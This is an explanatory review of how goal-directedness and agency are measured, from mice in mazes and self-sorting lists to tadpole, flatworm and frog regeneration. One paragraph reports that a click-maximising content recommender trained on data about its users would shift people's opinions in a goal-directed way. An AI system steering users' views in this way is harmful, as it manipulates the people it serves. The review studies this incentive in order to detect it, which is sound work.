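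| Mouse | Original maze | First run with cheese after the swap | After long practice with cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell reflex | Towards the smell | Towards the smell | Towards the smell |
| Trial-and-error learner | Towards the smell | Towards the smell | Away from the smell |
| Planner | Towards the smell | Away from the smell | Away from the smell |

The trial-and-error learner has no map and repeats whatever has brought it cheese before. The mice explore without rewards so that we can distinguish this learner from the planner. After long practice, both would turn away from the smell, so we could not tell them apart by looking only then. Both count as agents under Kenton and colleagues' definition, which does not depend on how a policy adapts.

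If the mouse turns away from the smell in nine of the ten test runs, the probability of this result is 0.9⁹ × 0.1 under the planner model and 0.1⁹ × 0.9 under the reflex model, a ratio of 9⁸, or about 43 million to 1. If the mouse keeps turning towards the smell, the result is harder to interpret, because the mouse may be following a reflex or may be a planner that didn't explore enough to discover the swap.

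MEG can separate the two mice in the altered maze only if it includes the minus sign. The reflex mouse now misses the cheese 90% of the time, so it still scores 0.53 bits on the standard version. With the sign, the reflex mouse scores −0.53 and the planning mouse scores +0.53. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour in familiar conditions, but they leave this to future work.

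The causal test can also correct earlier conclusions about a system's incentives. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a content recommender that aims to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks. Earlier researchers had concluded that such a system has no incentive to change people's opinions. But if the user model is built from data on past users, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and training would then produce a different policy. In that case, the system influences people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

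Like the other tests, this one has limitations. The researcher must be able to change how actions lead to outcomes and make the system aware of the change. The proof that the method finds the right agents also assumes that every agent chooses the best available policy after every intervention. In one example that breaks the assumptions, a human and a robot share an objective, and the method wrongly merges them into a single agent. MacDermott and colleagues add that the method gives only a yes or no answer, and that a researcher has to label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them.

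### Variables, boundaries and candidate goals

All four tests depend on what the researcher decides to measure. For example, a broken mouse that always turns left has an MEG of zero if we measure whether it gets the cheese, because it succeeds half the time. If we measure which way it turns, its MEG is 1 bit, the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions if we allow enough utility functions. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative.

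Excluding the mouse's own turns from the measurement avoids this problem, but we can still miss a goal. Suppose a second coin toss decides which arm is warm, and the mouse always goes to the warm one. It scores zero for cheese and 1 bit for warmth, so a researcher who records only the cheese will find no sign of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence in the chosen variables, not as proof that the system has no goal.

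Whether a system passes the causal test also depends on where we draw its boundary. The smell reflex fails on its own, but if a training program produced it by rewarding the mouse for finding cheese, retraining the mouse in the altered maze would produce the opposite reflex. The mouse and its training process therefore pass together. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about thermostats. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat won't adapt, but designers who knew of the change would have built a different one. They consider this an insight rather than a defect, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Under the definition used here, the thermostat still has a goal, even though it can't change how it pursues it.

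The number of agents can also depend on the level of detail at which the boundary is drawn. In an "actor-critic" system, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed model contains two agents: the actor, which tries to follow the critic's advice, and the critic, which tries to make accurate predictions. A coarser model contains a single agent that tries to get rewards. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate. A boundary can also enclose a whole group, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines this case.

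Finally, we can only compare goals we have thought of. The mouse might "want" to eat the cheese or just to be in the arm with the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a choice affects one outcome only through another, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. A high score for reaching the right arm therefore doesn't show whether the mouse cares about eating.

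We could also intervene by handing out cheese at random after each run, wherever the mouse ended up. A mouse that wanted to eat would stop caring where its turns led, whereas one that wanted to be in the arm with the cheese would carry on as before. Other goals might still fit both results, and we would need more experiments to tell them apart.

### Is agency in the system or in the observer's frame?

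In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame of reference. They split Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency into four conditions: the system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that the system does not settle.

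We could draw the boundary of a person using a stick, for example, at the hand or at the tip of the stick. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include, as Kenton and colleagues had already noted about their own method. Goals are too easy to find, since we can say that even a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether something adapts depends on what we count as a change. Our smell reflex adapts if we look at its turns, which vary with the smell, but not if we look at its rule, which stays the same.

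*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It finds conceptual and technical problems in the definition of MEG and also criticises the main alternative, looking for goals in a model's internal states. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

Abel and colleagues are right that the tests need a frame, but their examples don't support their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Someone who wants to keep the cheese safe has a good reason to measure whether the mouse gets it. Once we have chosen the variables and the intervention, whether the mouse turns away from the smell is a fact about the mouse, and other people can repeat the experiment. Some frames also predict much better than others. The rock's supposed goal doesn't help us predict where it will roll.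 Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we could choose between frames by their predictive power, which Dennett used to justify the intentional stance.

Predictive power won't always settle where to draw a system's boundary. The mouse alone and the mouse with its training process are both sensible systems to study, but only the second can revise the reflex, so we get different answers for the two. In practice, we can choose the boundary to suit the question. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) does something similar when it adopts the causal definition for AI systems under the name "functional agency", which concerns what a system does, not what it experiences.

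Speed also depends on a frame. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to their seat but moving relative to the platform, and physicists have an exact rule for converting one measurement into the other. Abel and colleagues offer no such rule for agency, and they leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof of their main claim to later work.

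## Sorting algorithms run by their own elements

A sorting algorithm puts a list in order, such as by turning 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. Normally, one program looks at the whole list and moves the numbers around. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each of 100 numbers its own copy of a simple rule and let the numbers move themselves. The goal was for the numbers to increase from left to right. They meant this as a toy model of how cells put the parts of a body in the right order. They chose sorting because anyone can read every line of the code, so nobody can attribute surprising behaviour to an undiscovered mechanism.

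They report two surprising results. The lists seemed to take detours around broken elements, and numbers that followed the same rule gathered together, although gathering isn't part of any rule. The lists certainly sort themselves, but whether they take detours depends on how we measure distance from the goal, and the gathering looks like a side effect of the sorting.

### The three rules

Each rule adapts an algorithm that computer science students learn early on:

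| Rule | What a number can see | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble | Its left and right neighbours | It swaps with the left neighbour if it is smaller, or with the right neighbour if it is larger |
| Insertion | Everything to its left | It swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller, but only once everything to its left is in order |
| Selection | The number in its target position, which is at first the far left | It swaps with that number if it is smaller; if the number there is smaller, its target shifts one place to the right |

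In the list 3, 2, 1, the bubble rule allows either neighbouring pair to swap first, and three swaps sort the list. Under the insertion rule, the 1 cannot move until the 2 and the 3 are in order. Under the selection rule, the 1 can swap directly with the 3, which sorts the list in one move.

All three versions sorted the list. The bubble and insertion versions needed about as many swaps as the ordinary algorithms, while the selection version needed 11 times as many as ordinary selection sort. When comparisons are also counted as steps, the ordinary bubble and insertion algorithms took 1.5 and 2.03 times as many steps as the new versions. Zhang and colleagues think this is because a number stops making comparisons once it is in place.

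They describe the rules as "open-loop" because no step checks whether a move had the desired effect, but this is a little misleading. Each number compares itself with another before it moves, and again if it is displaced, so the comparison provides feedback as a thermostat's reading does. If we swap two numbers in a list sorted by the bubble rule, they move back into place. The list therefore has a goal in the minimal sense, although the bubble rule uses no information about the list as a whole. It is a modest case of emergent agency, since the programmers wrote a local version of "in order" into every rule.

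### What frozen numbers do

Studies of sorting usually assume that every swap succeeds. Zhang and colleagues dropped this assumption by freezing some of the numbers. A movable frozen number never starts a swap, but others can still swap with it. An immovable one stays where it is. The error is the count of numbers that are smaller than their left neighbour when the run ends. These are averages over 100 runs:

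| Rule and kind of freezing | 1 frozen | 2 frozen | 3 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble, movable | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
| Selection, movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Bubble, immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection, immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

The ordinary algorithms ended with more errors than the self-moving versions, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that distributed control tolerates faults better. They do not explain the individual numbers, but we can largely explain them by working through the rules.

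Under the bubble rule, either number in a wrongly ordered pair can start the swap. A single frozen number that can still be moved therefore causes no errors, because its neighbours start every swap it would have started. No number can get past an immovable one by swapping with neighbours, so the numbers on each side sort themselves separately. This usually leaves two errors, because the largest number on the left is probably larger than the immovable one, and the smallest number on the right is probably smaller. Averaged over random lists of 100 numbers, the expected number of errors is 1.90, 3.67 and 5.35 for one, two and three immovable numbers, very close to the experimental results.

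The selection rule lets numbers swap places across a frozen number, so usually only the frozen number itself is out of place, which accounts for roughly one error per frozen number. If the 2 is immovable in the list 3, 2, 1, the bubble version is permanently stuck, while the selection version still swaps the 3 and the 1.

One reported figure does not fit the rules as described. In bubble sort with movable frozen numbers, a neighbouring pair can stay in the wrong order only if both numbers are frozen. Three frozen numbers can form at most two such pairs, but the reported average is 2.64. Either the program differs from the description or some runs stopped before the list had settled.

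### Does the list ever move away from its goal?

To look for delayed gratification, Zhang and colleagues tracked "Sortedness", the percentage of numbers that are larger than their left neighbour. (The first number has no left neighbour and counts as in order.) When Sortedness fell and then rose again, they calculated:

delayed gratification = (rise − fall) / fall

A fall of 2 points followed by a rise of 3 scores 0.5. All the algorithms, including the ordinary ones, showed some delayed gratification. To rule out random wandering, Zhang and colleagues checked whether frozen numbers changed the score. The bubble rule's average was 0.24 with no frozen numbers, and 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. The insertion rule's average rose from 1.10 to 1.19, and the selection rule's showed no clear trend. The researchers conclude that bubble and insertion lists backtrack more when they encounter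 frozen numbers and are not just wandering.

The formula is an awkward basis for this conclusion because it measures a detour's net gain relative to the initial fall. A fall of 4 points followed by a rise of 6 also scores 0.5. A higher average could mean that detours produced larger net gains relative to their falls, without becoming longer or more frequent.

Measuring progress by Sortedness has a more serious problem. The following argument is this report's own analysis, not Zhang and colleagues', and uses another standard measure of disorder, the number of inversions. An inversion is any pair of numbers in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. A sorted list has none, while a randomly ordered list of 100 different numbers has 2,475 on average, half of its 4,950 pairs.

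Bubble and insertion only swap two neighbours that are in the wrong order. The swap corrects that pair and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged, because every other number is still on the same side of both neighbours. Each swap therefore removes exactly one inversion, so by this measure the list never moves further from sorted order.

A list of four numbers shows how the two measures come apart:

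| List | Inversions | Neighbouring pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 3 |

The first step swaps the 4 and the 1. Inversions fall from 4 to 3, but the number of correctly ordered neighbouring pairs also falls, from 2 to 1, because the swap breaks up two such pairs (3, 4 and 1, 2) and creates only one. Sortedness drops from 75% to 50% and then climbs to 100%. If the flat step counts as part of the climb, this run scores 1 for delayed gratification. But there was no obstacle, and neither rule allowed any other first move, because the 4 and the 1 were the only neighbours in the wrong order.

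The experiment's swap counts fit this account. Bubble lists took 2,448.8 swaps on average, insertion lists 2,482.8, and lists that mixed the two rules 2,476.0, all close to the expected 2,475 inversions. Lists that sometimes undid their progress would have needed extra swaps. Selection lists needed only 1,095.5 because a long jump to the left can remove several inversions at once.

Whether a route counts as a detour depends on how we measure distance, so we have to choose the measure before adding the obstacle. If we measure along the path a person takes round a wall, they are always getting closer to the door, and the detour disappears. Without the wall, the distance to the door is a straight line, and the person increases that distance to get round the wall. Without frozen numbers, the distance to a sorted list is the number of neighbour swaps still needed, which equals the number of inversions.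 A bubble or insertion list never increases this distance, whichever numbers are frozen. If an immovable number is in the way, the list stays stuck, like the magnet that can't get round an obstacle.

Selection, by contrast, can get past an immovable number. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a detour with a 3 that is blocked from the third position by an immovable number, so it goes to the fourth. Sortedness falls, then rises again when a 5 and a 6 swap. The selection rule sends each number toward a particular position, and this looks like real rerouting. But under selection, delayed gratification showed no clear relation to the number of frozen elements. The trend appeared only under the other two rules, which can't get past an immovable number.

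The rise from 0.24 to 0.37 still needs an explanation. Frozen numbers block some swaps and so change the order of the others, which could easily alter how the neighbour count rises and falls. The data do not establish that the list goes back because it has met an obstacle.

### Why numbers with the same rule gather

When every number runs its own rule, a list can mix rules, which is impossible with one central program. Zhang and colleagues call a number's rule its "algotype" and assigned algotypes at random. Every mixture sorted itself completely. They also measured the share of neighbours with the same algotype during sorting. With two rules, this share started at about 0.5, rose, and then had to return to about 0.5 because the final order depends only on the numbers' values.

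For a control, they ran lists in which the two algotypes were different in name only, so all the numbers followed the same rule. They also ran mixed lists with repeated values, which had ten copies of each number from 1 to 10. These are the peaks:

| Mixture | Two different rules | Control with one rule | Two rules, repeated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
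| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The control peaks are above 0.5 because the share fluctuates during a run and the peak is its highest value. We should therefore compare 0.72 with 0.65, not 0.5. The three differences are 0.07, 0.04 and 0.12, while the control peaks varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.04 or 0.05. For bubble and insertion, the effect is about as large as the variation between runs, though averages over 100 runs are precise enough to detect it. In a mixture of all three rules, the peak was 0.62. Zhang and colleagues say this mixture also began at 0.5, but three equally common types should begin at about 0.33.

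They attribute the gathering to a difference in speed. Numbers using the selection rule need far fewer swaps, so they reach their places early and stand together. The slower numbers then catch up and split the groups. Lists with repeated values test this explanation, because two 5s with different rules can stand in either order in a sorted list, so sorting no longer has to break up a group. In both mixtures that included selection, the gathering lasted to the end, with average final values of 0.65 and 0.70. In the mixture of bubble and insertion, which need similar numbers of swaps, it peaked only 13% of the way through.

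This supports the speed explanation because the groups lasted, whether or not they grew. Zhang and colleagues overstate the result when they say that both final values are higher than the peaks in lists without repeats. The final value of 0.70 is barely above the earlier peak of 0.69, and the other, 0.65, is below the earlier 0.72.

Speed in this sense does not explain why bubble and insertion numbers gather at all, but the rules suggest a reason. An insertion number waits until everything to its left is in order, whereas bubble numbers start moving at once. Suppose two waiting insertion numbers have only bubble numbers between them, and the left one is larger. The bubble numbers keep swapping until every adjacent pair that includes one of them is in order. If any remained between the two insertion numbers, the values would have to rise from the larger number to the smaller one, which is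 impossible. So the bubble numbers leave that gap and collect in others, and the two insertion numbers end up side by side.

Here is one run in which this happens, with *b* for bubble and *i* for insertion:

```
5i  3b  4b  2i    1 of 3 neighbouring pairs has the same rule
3b  5i  4b  2i    0 of 3
3b  4b  5i  2i    2 of 3
3b  4b  2i  5i    2 of 3
3b  2i  4b  5i    0 of 3
2i  3b  4b  5i    1 of 3
```

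The insertion numbers come together while they wait, then separate as the 2 moves to the front. In a long list, most of them have to wait at first, which would explain why the peak comes early. A simulation could test whether this accounts for the full size of the effect.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gathering can also "aim for a specific parameter value", such as 0.69. That would be a second goal, which nobody programmed. We can work out the result of a perturbation test from the rules. Suppose we exchange two 5s with different algotypes in a finished list with repeated values, to break up a group. They stay where we put them, because every rule swaps two numbers only if one is strictly smaller than the other. If we exchange a 5 and a 6 instead, the rules put them back in order. Sorted order is therefore a target for the list, and gathering is only a by-product of reaching it.

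In a final experiment, one group sorted upwards and the other downwards. The lists began at about 50% Sortedness. They ended at 42.5% when bubble numbers sorted downwards and selection numbers upwards, at 73.73% when bubble sorted upwards and insertion downwards, and at 38.31% when selection sorted downwards and insertion upwards. The bubble group moved the list towards its own order against both other groups, and selection did so against insertion. None of the lists became fully sorted in either direction, so a list that mixes rules can still have a goal, but only if the rules agree on the order.

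### A different system, or an overlooked one?

The sorting study has attracted more discussion on podcasts than in journals. In the podcast episode *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*, Hall (2026) criticised the claim that well-known algorithms behave in ways nobody had noticed. A listener, vladiim, posted the objection on a forum in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* The objection is that if each element acts by itself on local rules, the researcher is no longer studying the original algorithm but a system of many interacting agents, and researchers have known since the Game of Life that simple local rules can produce complicated patterns. On this view, it is no surprise that agents with different strategies end up in separate groups.

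The first half of this objection is right about the gathering. A conventional sorting program has a single controller, so it has no mixture of algotypes that could separate. The gathering occurred in a new system that Zhang and colleagues built, and they openly name central control as one of two usual assumptions they dropped. The objection has less force against their claims about detours, because they also found delayed gratification in the ordinary algorithms. Those claims fail instead because of the choice of measure.

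The second half is hasty, because knowing that local rules can produce patterns does not tell us which pattern a particular set of rules will produce. Anyone who calls the gathering obvious should also have been able to predict that it would last in two of the mixtures with repeated values and fade in the third.

Levin's side of the argument rests on this gap between knowing the rules and knowing what they will do. Zhang and colleagues write that "there is no magic here" and that everything follows from the rules, but they point out that people who had taught and used these algorithms for decades had not predicted the behaviour. They warn that simple code can make us think we understand a system's abilities because we understand, or even wrote, its parts. This is a good reason to run experiments on familiar systems, but it does not show that the behaviour they reveal is agency. The R pentomino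 has no goal, yet its fate also surprised people who knew the complete rule.

Levin raises a more ambitious explanation in the recorded conversation *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*. He asks whether numbers might "prefer" neighbours with the same rule because such neighbours are more predictable. Friston, a neuroscientist known for a theory in which living things act to minimise surprise, replies that the numbers could be described this way. He suggests first looking for an energy function, a quantity that the sorting always lowers, and gives the sum of the squared differences between neighbours as a simple example.

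That example fails on the short list above, because going from 3, 4, 1, 2 to 3, 1, 4, 2 raises the total from 11 to 17. A reversed list also has the same total as a sorted one. The number of inversions meets Friston's requirement for bubble and insertion lists. It contains no term for algotypes, so we don't need a preference for similar neighbours to describe the sorting. Friston treats talk of goals as an optional way of describing a process to somebody else, one that adds nothing to how the process works.

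Goldstein points out that a list with large groups has a shorter description. Instead of giving every number's algotype, we can write that the first five follow one rule and the next three another. Levin wonders whether the algotypes belong in the description, since they no longer matter once the numbers are in order. Goldstein answers that an observer can't assume the list has finished moving. As with the mouse and the warm arm, the apparent goal depends on which variables the observer records.

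Levin also compares the gathering to a hidden motive in psychology, which an observer would miss by reading the rules. The comparison would be stronger if the numbers regrouped after someone separated them, because a person with a hidden motive usually finds another way to act on it when blocked.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication or a peer-reviewed criticism of the study. Nobody seems to have published a null model either, meaning a simpler simulation that shows how much gathering to expect without any special tendency. Zhang and colleagues have made their code public, so a null model would not be hard to build. One version would give every number the bubble rule but let half of them act only half as often. If the fast and slow numbers gathered as strongly as the real mixtures did, a difference in speed would be enough to explain the effect.

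## Cells that build and repair a body

Zhang and colleagues meant their self-sorting lists as a toy model of what embryos do with real organs. A frog embryo gets its eyes, nostrils and jaws into the right places although no single cell can sense the whole face. The cells might only follow a fixed sequence of growth that usually produces a face, or they might also correct errors as the face forms. Levin and his collaborators have tried to find out by deforming tadpoles, blocking signals between the cells of flatworms and treating the stumps of frogs' legs.

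### Tadpoles with misplaced organs

If every organ travelled a set distance in a set direction, an organ that started in the wrong place would finish in the wrong place. Suppose a jaw normally moves four units, from position 2 to position 6 on a scale along the head. A jaw that starts at 3 would end up at 7, one unit off. If something corrects its position, the jaw moves only three units and stops at 6.

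In *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) looked for this kind of correction in the African clawed frog. In early embryos, they disabled a protein that pumps hydrogen ions across cell membranes, which changed the cells' voltage and acidity and produced tadpoles with a range of facial deformities. Then they tracked the tadpoles and measured their faces with geometric morphometrics, a method that marks the same points on every face, removes differences in overall size, position and rotation, and compares the resulting shapes. Tracking matters because deaths among the worst-affected animals could make the average face look more normal without any organ moving.

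Over the first few months, the deformed jaws and gill arches came closer to their normal shapes and positions. The misplaced structures also moved along and across the head in ways that differed significantly from normal movements. Moving a set distance in a set direction can't explain this. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, adds that the organs sometimes overshoot and have to move back a little. Systems that correct errors after a delay often overshoot.

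Levin describes how deformed tadpoles, which he calls "Picasso tadpoles", turn into largely normal frogs, but much of the correction happens before metamorphosis. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* reports that tadpoles can remodel a deformed face before metamorphosis and without the thyroid hormone that drives it. Rose and colleagues found in 2015 that the facial cartilage of untreated tadpoles also becomes less varied before metamorphosis. The deformed tadpoles may therefore benefit from a process that makes all tadpoles' faces more alike. That process could still be goal-directed, since a thermostat also works in ordinary weather, but the correction need not be a special response to damage.

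The correction also has limits, as the "static" defects in that title suggest. Nobody had established how a tadpole detects a defect or what starts the remodelling. Still, the evidence is better than it was for the eater in the Game of Life, which recovers only when a collision supplies the right cell, because these tadpoles began with many different deformities and their faces changed towards the same form. Disabling the pump affects many tissues, and some of the recovery could come from that effect wearing off, so surgically displacing a healthy organ would be a cleaner experiment.

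### Flatworms that grow a second head

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece. A fragment cut from the middle normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. The cells have to coordinate over distances much longer than a cell. One way they communicate is through gap junctions, channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly between neighbouring cells.

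Oviedo and colleagues (2010) temporarily blocked these channels in *Dugesia japonica* and got worms with a head at each end. According to the review *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, these worms grew two heads again when researchers cut them in plain water, long after the drug had gone. The usual blocking drug is octanol. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that it becomes undetectable after the worms spend a few hours in clean water and does not alter their genetic sequences, so leftover drug and mutation are poor explanations for the second head.

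Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, looked more closely at the treated worms that seemed normal. According to the Allen Institute, about 25% of the treated worms grew two heads and 72% grew one. When the researchers cut the one-headed worms again in plain water, they got two-headed and one-headed worms in the same ratio as before. If the drug had failed to work on these worms, none should have regrown with two heads. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between none and 25%, because at a true rate of 25%, a sample of only 20 fragments will contain at least one two-headed worm more than 99% of the time.

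The normal-looking worms had changed in a way that nobody could see until they were cut. Durant and colleagues compared them with untreated worms and found a different pattern of resting potential, the steady voltage across each cell's membrane. In a passage that The Scientist quotes, they reported no difference in tissue structure, in the activity of key genes that distinguish head from tail, or in the distribution of stem cells. When they reversed the electrical change, the worms regenerated normally again. This is better evidence than the difference alone because it suggests that the voltage helps determine how the worms regenerate.

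The review describes work by Beane and colleagues, who also produced two-headed worms with a different drug. This drug opens chloride channels, and they used it in a solution that made the voltage across the membranes smaller. A drug that made the voltage larger produced worms with no head.

These results show that something other than the DNA sequence helps determine what a worm rebuilds, and that a brief disturbance can permanently change what it rebuilds. They are less clear evidence that the worm is pursuing a goal. A system with one target should reach it from different starting points, but a treated worm that looks normal regenerates with one head or two, apparently at random. A Tufts University thesis on the same result, *The Biophysical Regulation of Target Morphology in the Planarian Flatworm*, calls the targets "multistable", meaning that the system can settle into any of several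 states.

Changes in head shape are better evidence that flatworms return to a target shape. In the octanol experiment on another flatworm, *Girardia dorotocephala*, some worms grew heads shaped like those of other species. Over the following weeks, with no further cutting, these worms remodelled their heads into the shape normal for their own species.

### How cells could hold a target and act on it

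All living cells keep a voltage across their membranes, not only nerve cells. Pumps and channels in the membrane maintain it by moving ions in and out, and gap junctions let current flow between neighbours. A simple model of one cell in a sheet is:

C × dVᵢ/dt = −I(Vᵢ) + g × Σⱼ (Vⱼ − Vᵢ)

Here Vᵢ is the cell's voltage, C is its capacity to hold charge, and I(Vᵢ) is the current leaving through its own membrane. The last term adds up the voltage differences between the cell and its neighbours, and *g* measures how easily current crosses the gap junctions.

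Many channels open or close in response to voltage, so a cell can have two stable voltages, such as −50 and −20 millivolts. If a cell at −20 sits between two neighbours at −50, they pull its voltage down with a strength of *g* × 60, where *g* is the conductance of each gap junction. If the cell's own channels can counteract this pull, it stays near −20 and the tissue keeps a pattern. If *g* is too large, the cell falls to −50 and the pattern disappears. If *g* is zero, the cells can't influence one another electrically. Temporarily blocking the gap junctions could therefore let some cells switch to the other voltage and stay there after the block ends.

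*Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* explicitly compares other tissues with the brain, where memory is thought to depend on ion channels and electrical connections between cells. Many other tissues have both. *Looking for keys in model organisms* (Rorot, 2026) is a philosophical study of how biologists apply ideas from neuroscience to organisms without brains. Rorot calls the first versions of such comparisons "sketches" because they are incomplete, rest on rules of thumb and may turn out to be wrong, though they can still guide research.

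A goal requires more than a stored pattern. Something must also compare the present state with the stored one and reduce the difference, as a thermostat does. Levin and Resnik expect this of any substantial agent. Salamanders seem to do something like this when they regrow a limb. Levin points out that they regrow the missing part wherever the limb was severed, and stop when the limb is complete.

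The cells could do this without any of them containing a plan of the limb. Suppose the positions along the limb are numbered from 1 at the shoulder to 10 at the fingertips. Suppose also that the surface of a wound always takes the value 10, and that cells divide wherever neighbouring values differ by more than 1, filling in the missing values. A cut at 4 leaves a 4 next to a 10, so the cells add 5 to 9. After a cut at 7, they add only 8 and 9. Growth stops when no gaps remain. Developmental biologists call this filling-in intercalation. The limb has a target, but each cell only compares its value with those of its neighbours, as under the bubble rule.

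McMillen and Levin describe a case that is harder to explain this way. When an experimenter grafts an amphibian's tail onto its flank, the tail slowly turns into a limb. The cells at the tip become toes, even though they are tail-tip cells at the tip of a tail and nothing is wrong in their immediate surroundings. They conclude that the error exists only at the level of the whole body. Information from the flank must reach the tip, but it could travel through the tail one stretch of tissue at a time. It would help to know whether the tip starts to change before the tissue between it and the flank has changed.

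Reaching the same end by different means is also a sign of a goal. *Bioelectric networks* (Levin, 2023) describes an example in newts, whose kidney tubules are normally rings of several cells. When the cells are abnormally large, fewer of them form a tubule of the same size. When they are huge, single cells bend round on themselves to form it. Something regulates the size of the tubule rather than the number of cells in it.

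### Frog legs from a one-day treatment

Adult clawed frogs can't regrow a lost leg, and the stump usually heals into a spike of cartilage. Murugan and colleagues (2022) amputated the hind legs of adult frogs and covered some of the stumps for 24 hours with a silicone cap containing five drugs in a silk-based gel. Other frogs got the cap without the drugs or no treatment. The researchers followed the animals for 18 months.

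The treated frogs grew back much more than a spike. The new tissue included skin, bone, blood vessels and nerves. It responded to touch, and the frogs could use it to swim. It was more complex and sensitive than what grew in the comparison groups, but it was not a complete leg, and the toe-like projections at its end contained no bone.

An earlier experiment used an electrical trigger in younger animals. Physics Today's *Bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure* describes regrown legs with moving muscles, toes and toenails, and states that the applied change in voltage contained no information about any of these parts. The one-day drug treatment likewise didn't specify where the bones should go.

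This shows that the instructions for much of a leg were already in the frog, but not that the cells were working towards a leg. Pushing the first in a line of dominoes also starts a pattern that the push doesn't specify, and the dominoes have no goal. To test for a goal, researchers would have to interfere with the leg while it was growing. For example, they could cut two regrowing legs at different levels after nine months and give no more drugs. If each leg replaced only what it had lost and stopped at the usual length, the cells would be correcting an error. If growth continued from the cut at the same rate as before and each leg ended up short, the treatment probably set off a long chain of events with no target.

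### Levin's framework

Levin calls his framework the Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere, or TAME. It treats the possible shapes of a body as a problem space that cells move through together. A deformed tadpole and a normal one are at different points in this space, but both move towards the same region. TAME doesn't attribute human thought to tissues.

Levin and Resnik measure the size of a system's goals by its "cognitive light cone", the region of space and time in which a departure from the goal can prompt the system to act. The name comes from physics, where a light cone contains the events that a signal from a given point could reach. A cell that regulates its own acidity responds to conditions inside itself over a short time. The cells of a regrowing salamander limb, as a group, respond to an error that extends over centimetres and takes weeks to correct. A researcher could estimate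 the size of the cone by making disturbances at increasing distances and noting where the corrections stop.

On this view, communication between cells determines how big their goals are. McMillen and Levin describe an experiment in which scratches divide the sheet of cells that will become an embryo into islands. Until the scratches heal, each island is cut off from the others and starts to form its own embryo, which can result in conjoined twins. The genes are unchanged, but there are now two targets instead of one. McMillen and Levin interpret cancer as a similar loss of scale, in which cells isolated from their tissue's signals go back to behaving like single-celled organisms.

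In this framework, a claim of agency is a hypothesis about how to control a system, with methods ranging from rewiring to training. Levin and Resnik propose judging the hypothesis by efficiency, which compares the information and effort a researcher puts in with the result. Their example is the frog leg, which grew for a year and a half after a one-day treatment.

As a test for goals, this ratio has the same weakness as the frog-leg experiment. A high ratio shows that the system contributes most of the work, but this is also true of dominoes. The ratio is more useful for learning how to get a result with little intervention. Even for that purpose, the frog-leg experiment does not clearly favour thinking in terms of goals, because Murugan and colleagues chose drugs with known effects, such as reducing inflammation and scarring and promoting nerve growth. Conventional biologists choose drugs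 in the same way.

### Conflicts that the parts cannot settle alone

Watson explains more precisely how a whole can have a goal that its parts lack. He combines ideas from physics, problem-solving and the theory of learning networks, and asks how well a system resolves conflicts between its parts. Each part acts only to reduce its own strain, and a group of parts acting this way can get stuck.

Here is a small example of the problem. Four cells, A to D, can each be in one of two states, plus or minus. A and B have a strong connection that produces 2 units of strain if their states differ, and so do C and D. The connections from A to C and from B to D are weaker and produce 1 unit each. Suppose that A and B are plus while C and D are minus:

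| | A | B | C | D | Total strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | + | + | − | − | 2 |
| C switches | + | + | + | − | 3 |
| D switches as well | + | + | + | + | 0 |

Whichever cell switches first, the total strain rises from 2 to 3, and that cell's own strain also rises. If each cell responds only to its own strain, none will switch first. The group can reach zero if C and D switch together, or if it tolerates the extra strain for one step, which fits Watson's description of delayed gratification.

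In Watson's account, the group can find the right combination by learning. Past experience changes the connections between the parts until parts that should move together tend to do so. The resulting ability belongs to the whole in the sense that it lies in the arrangement of the connections, not in any single part. Watson can then measure agency by comparing the whole's ability to resolve its conflicts with that of the parts acting separately.

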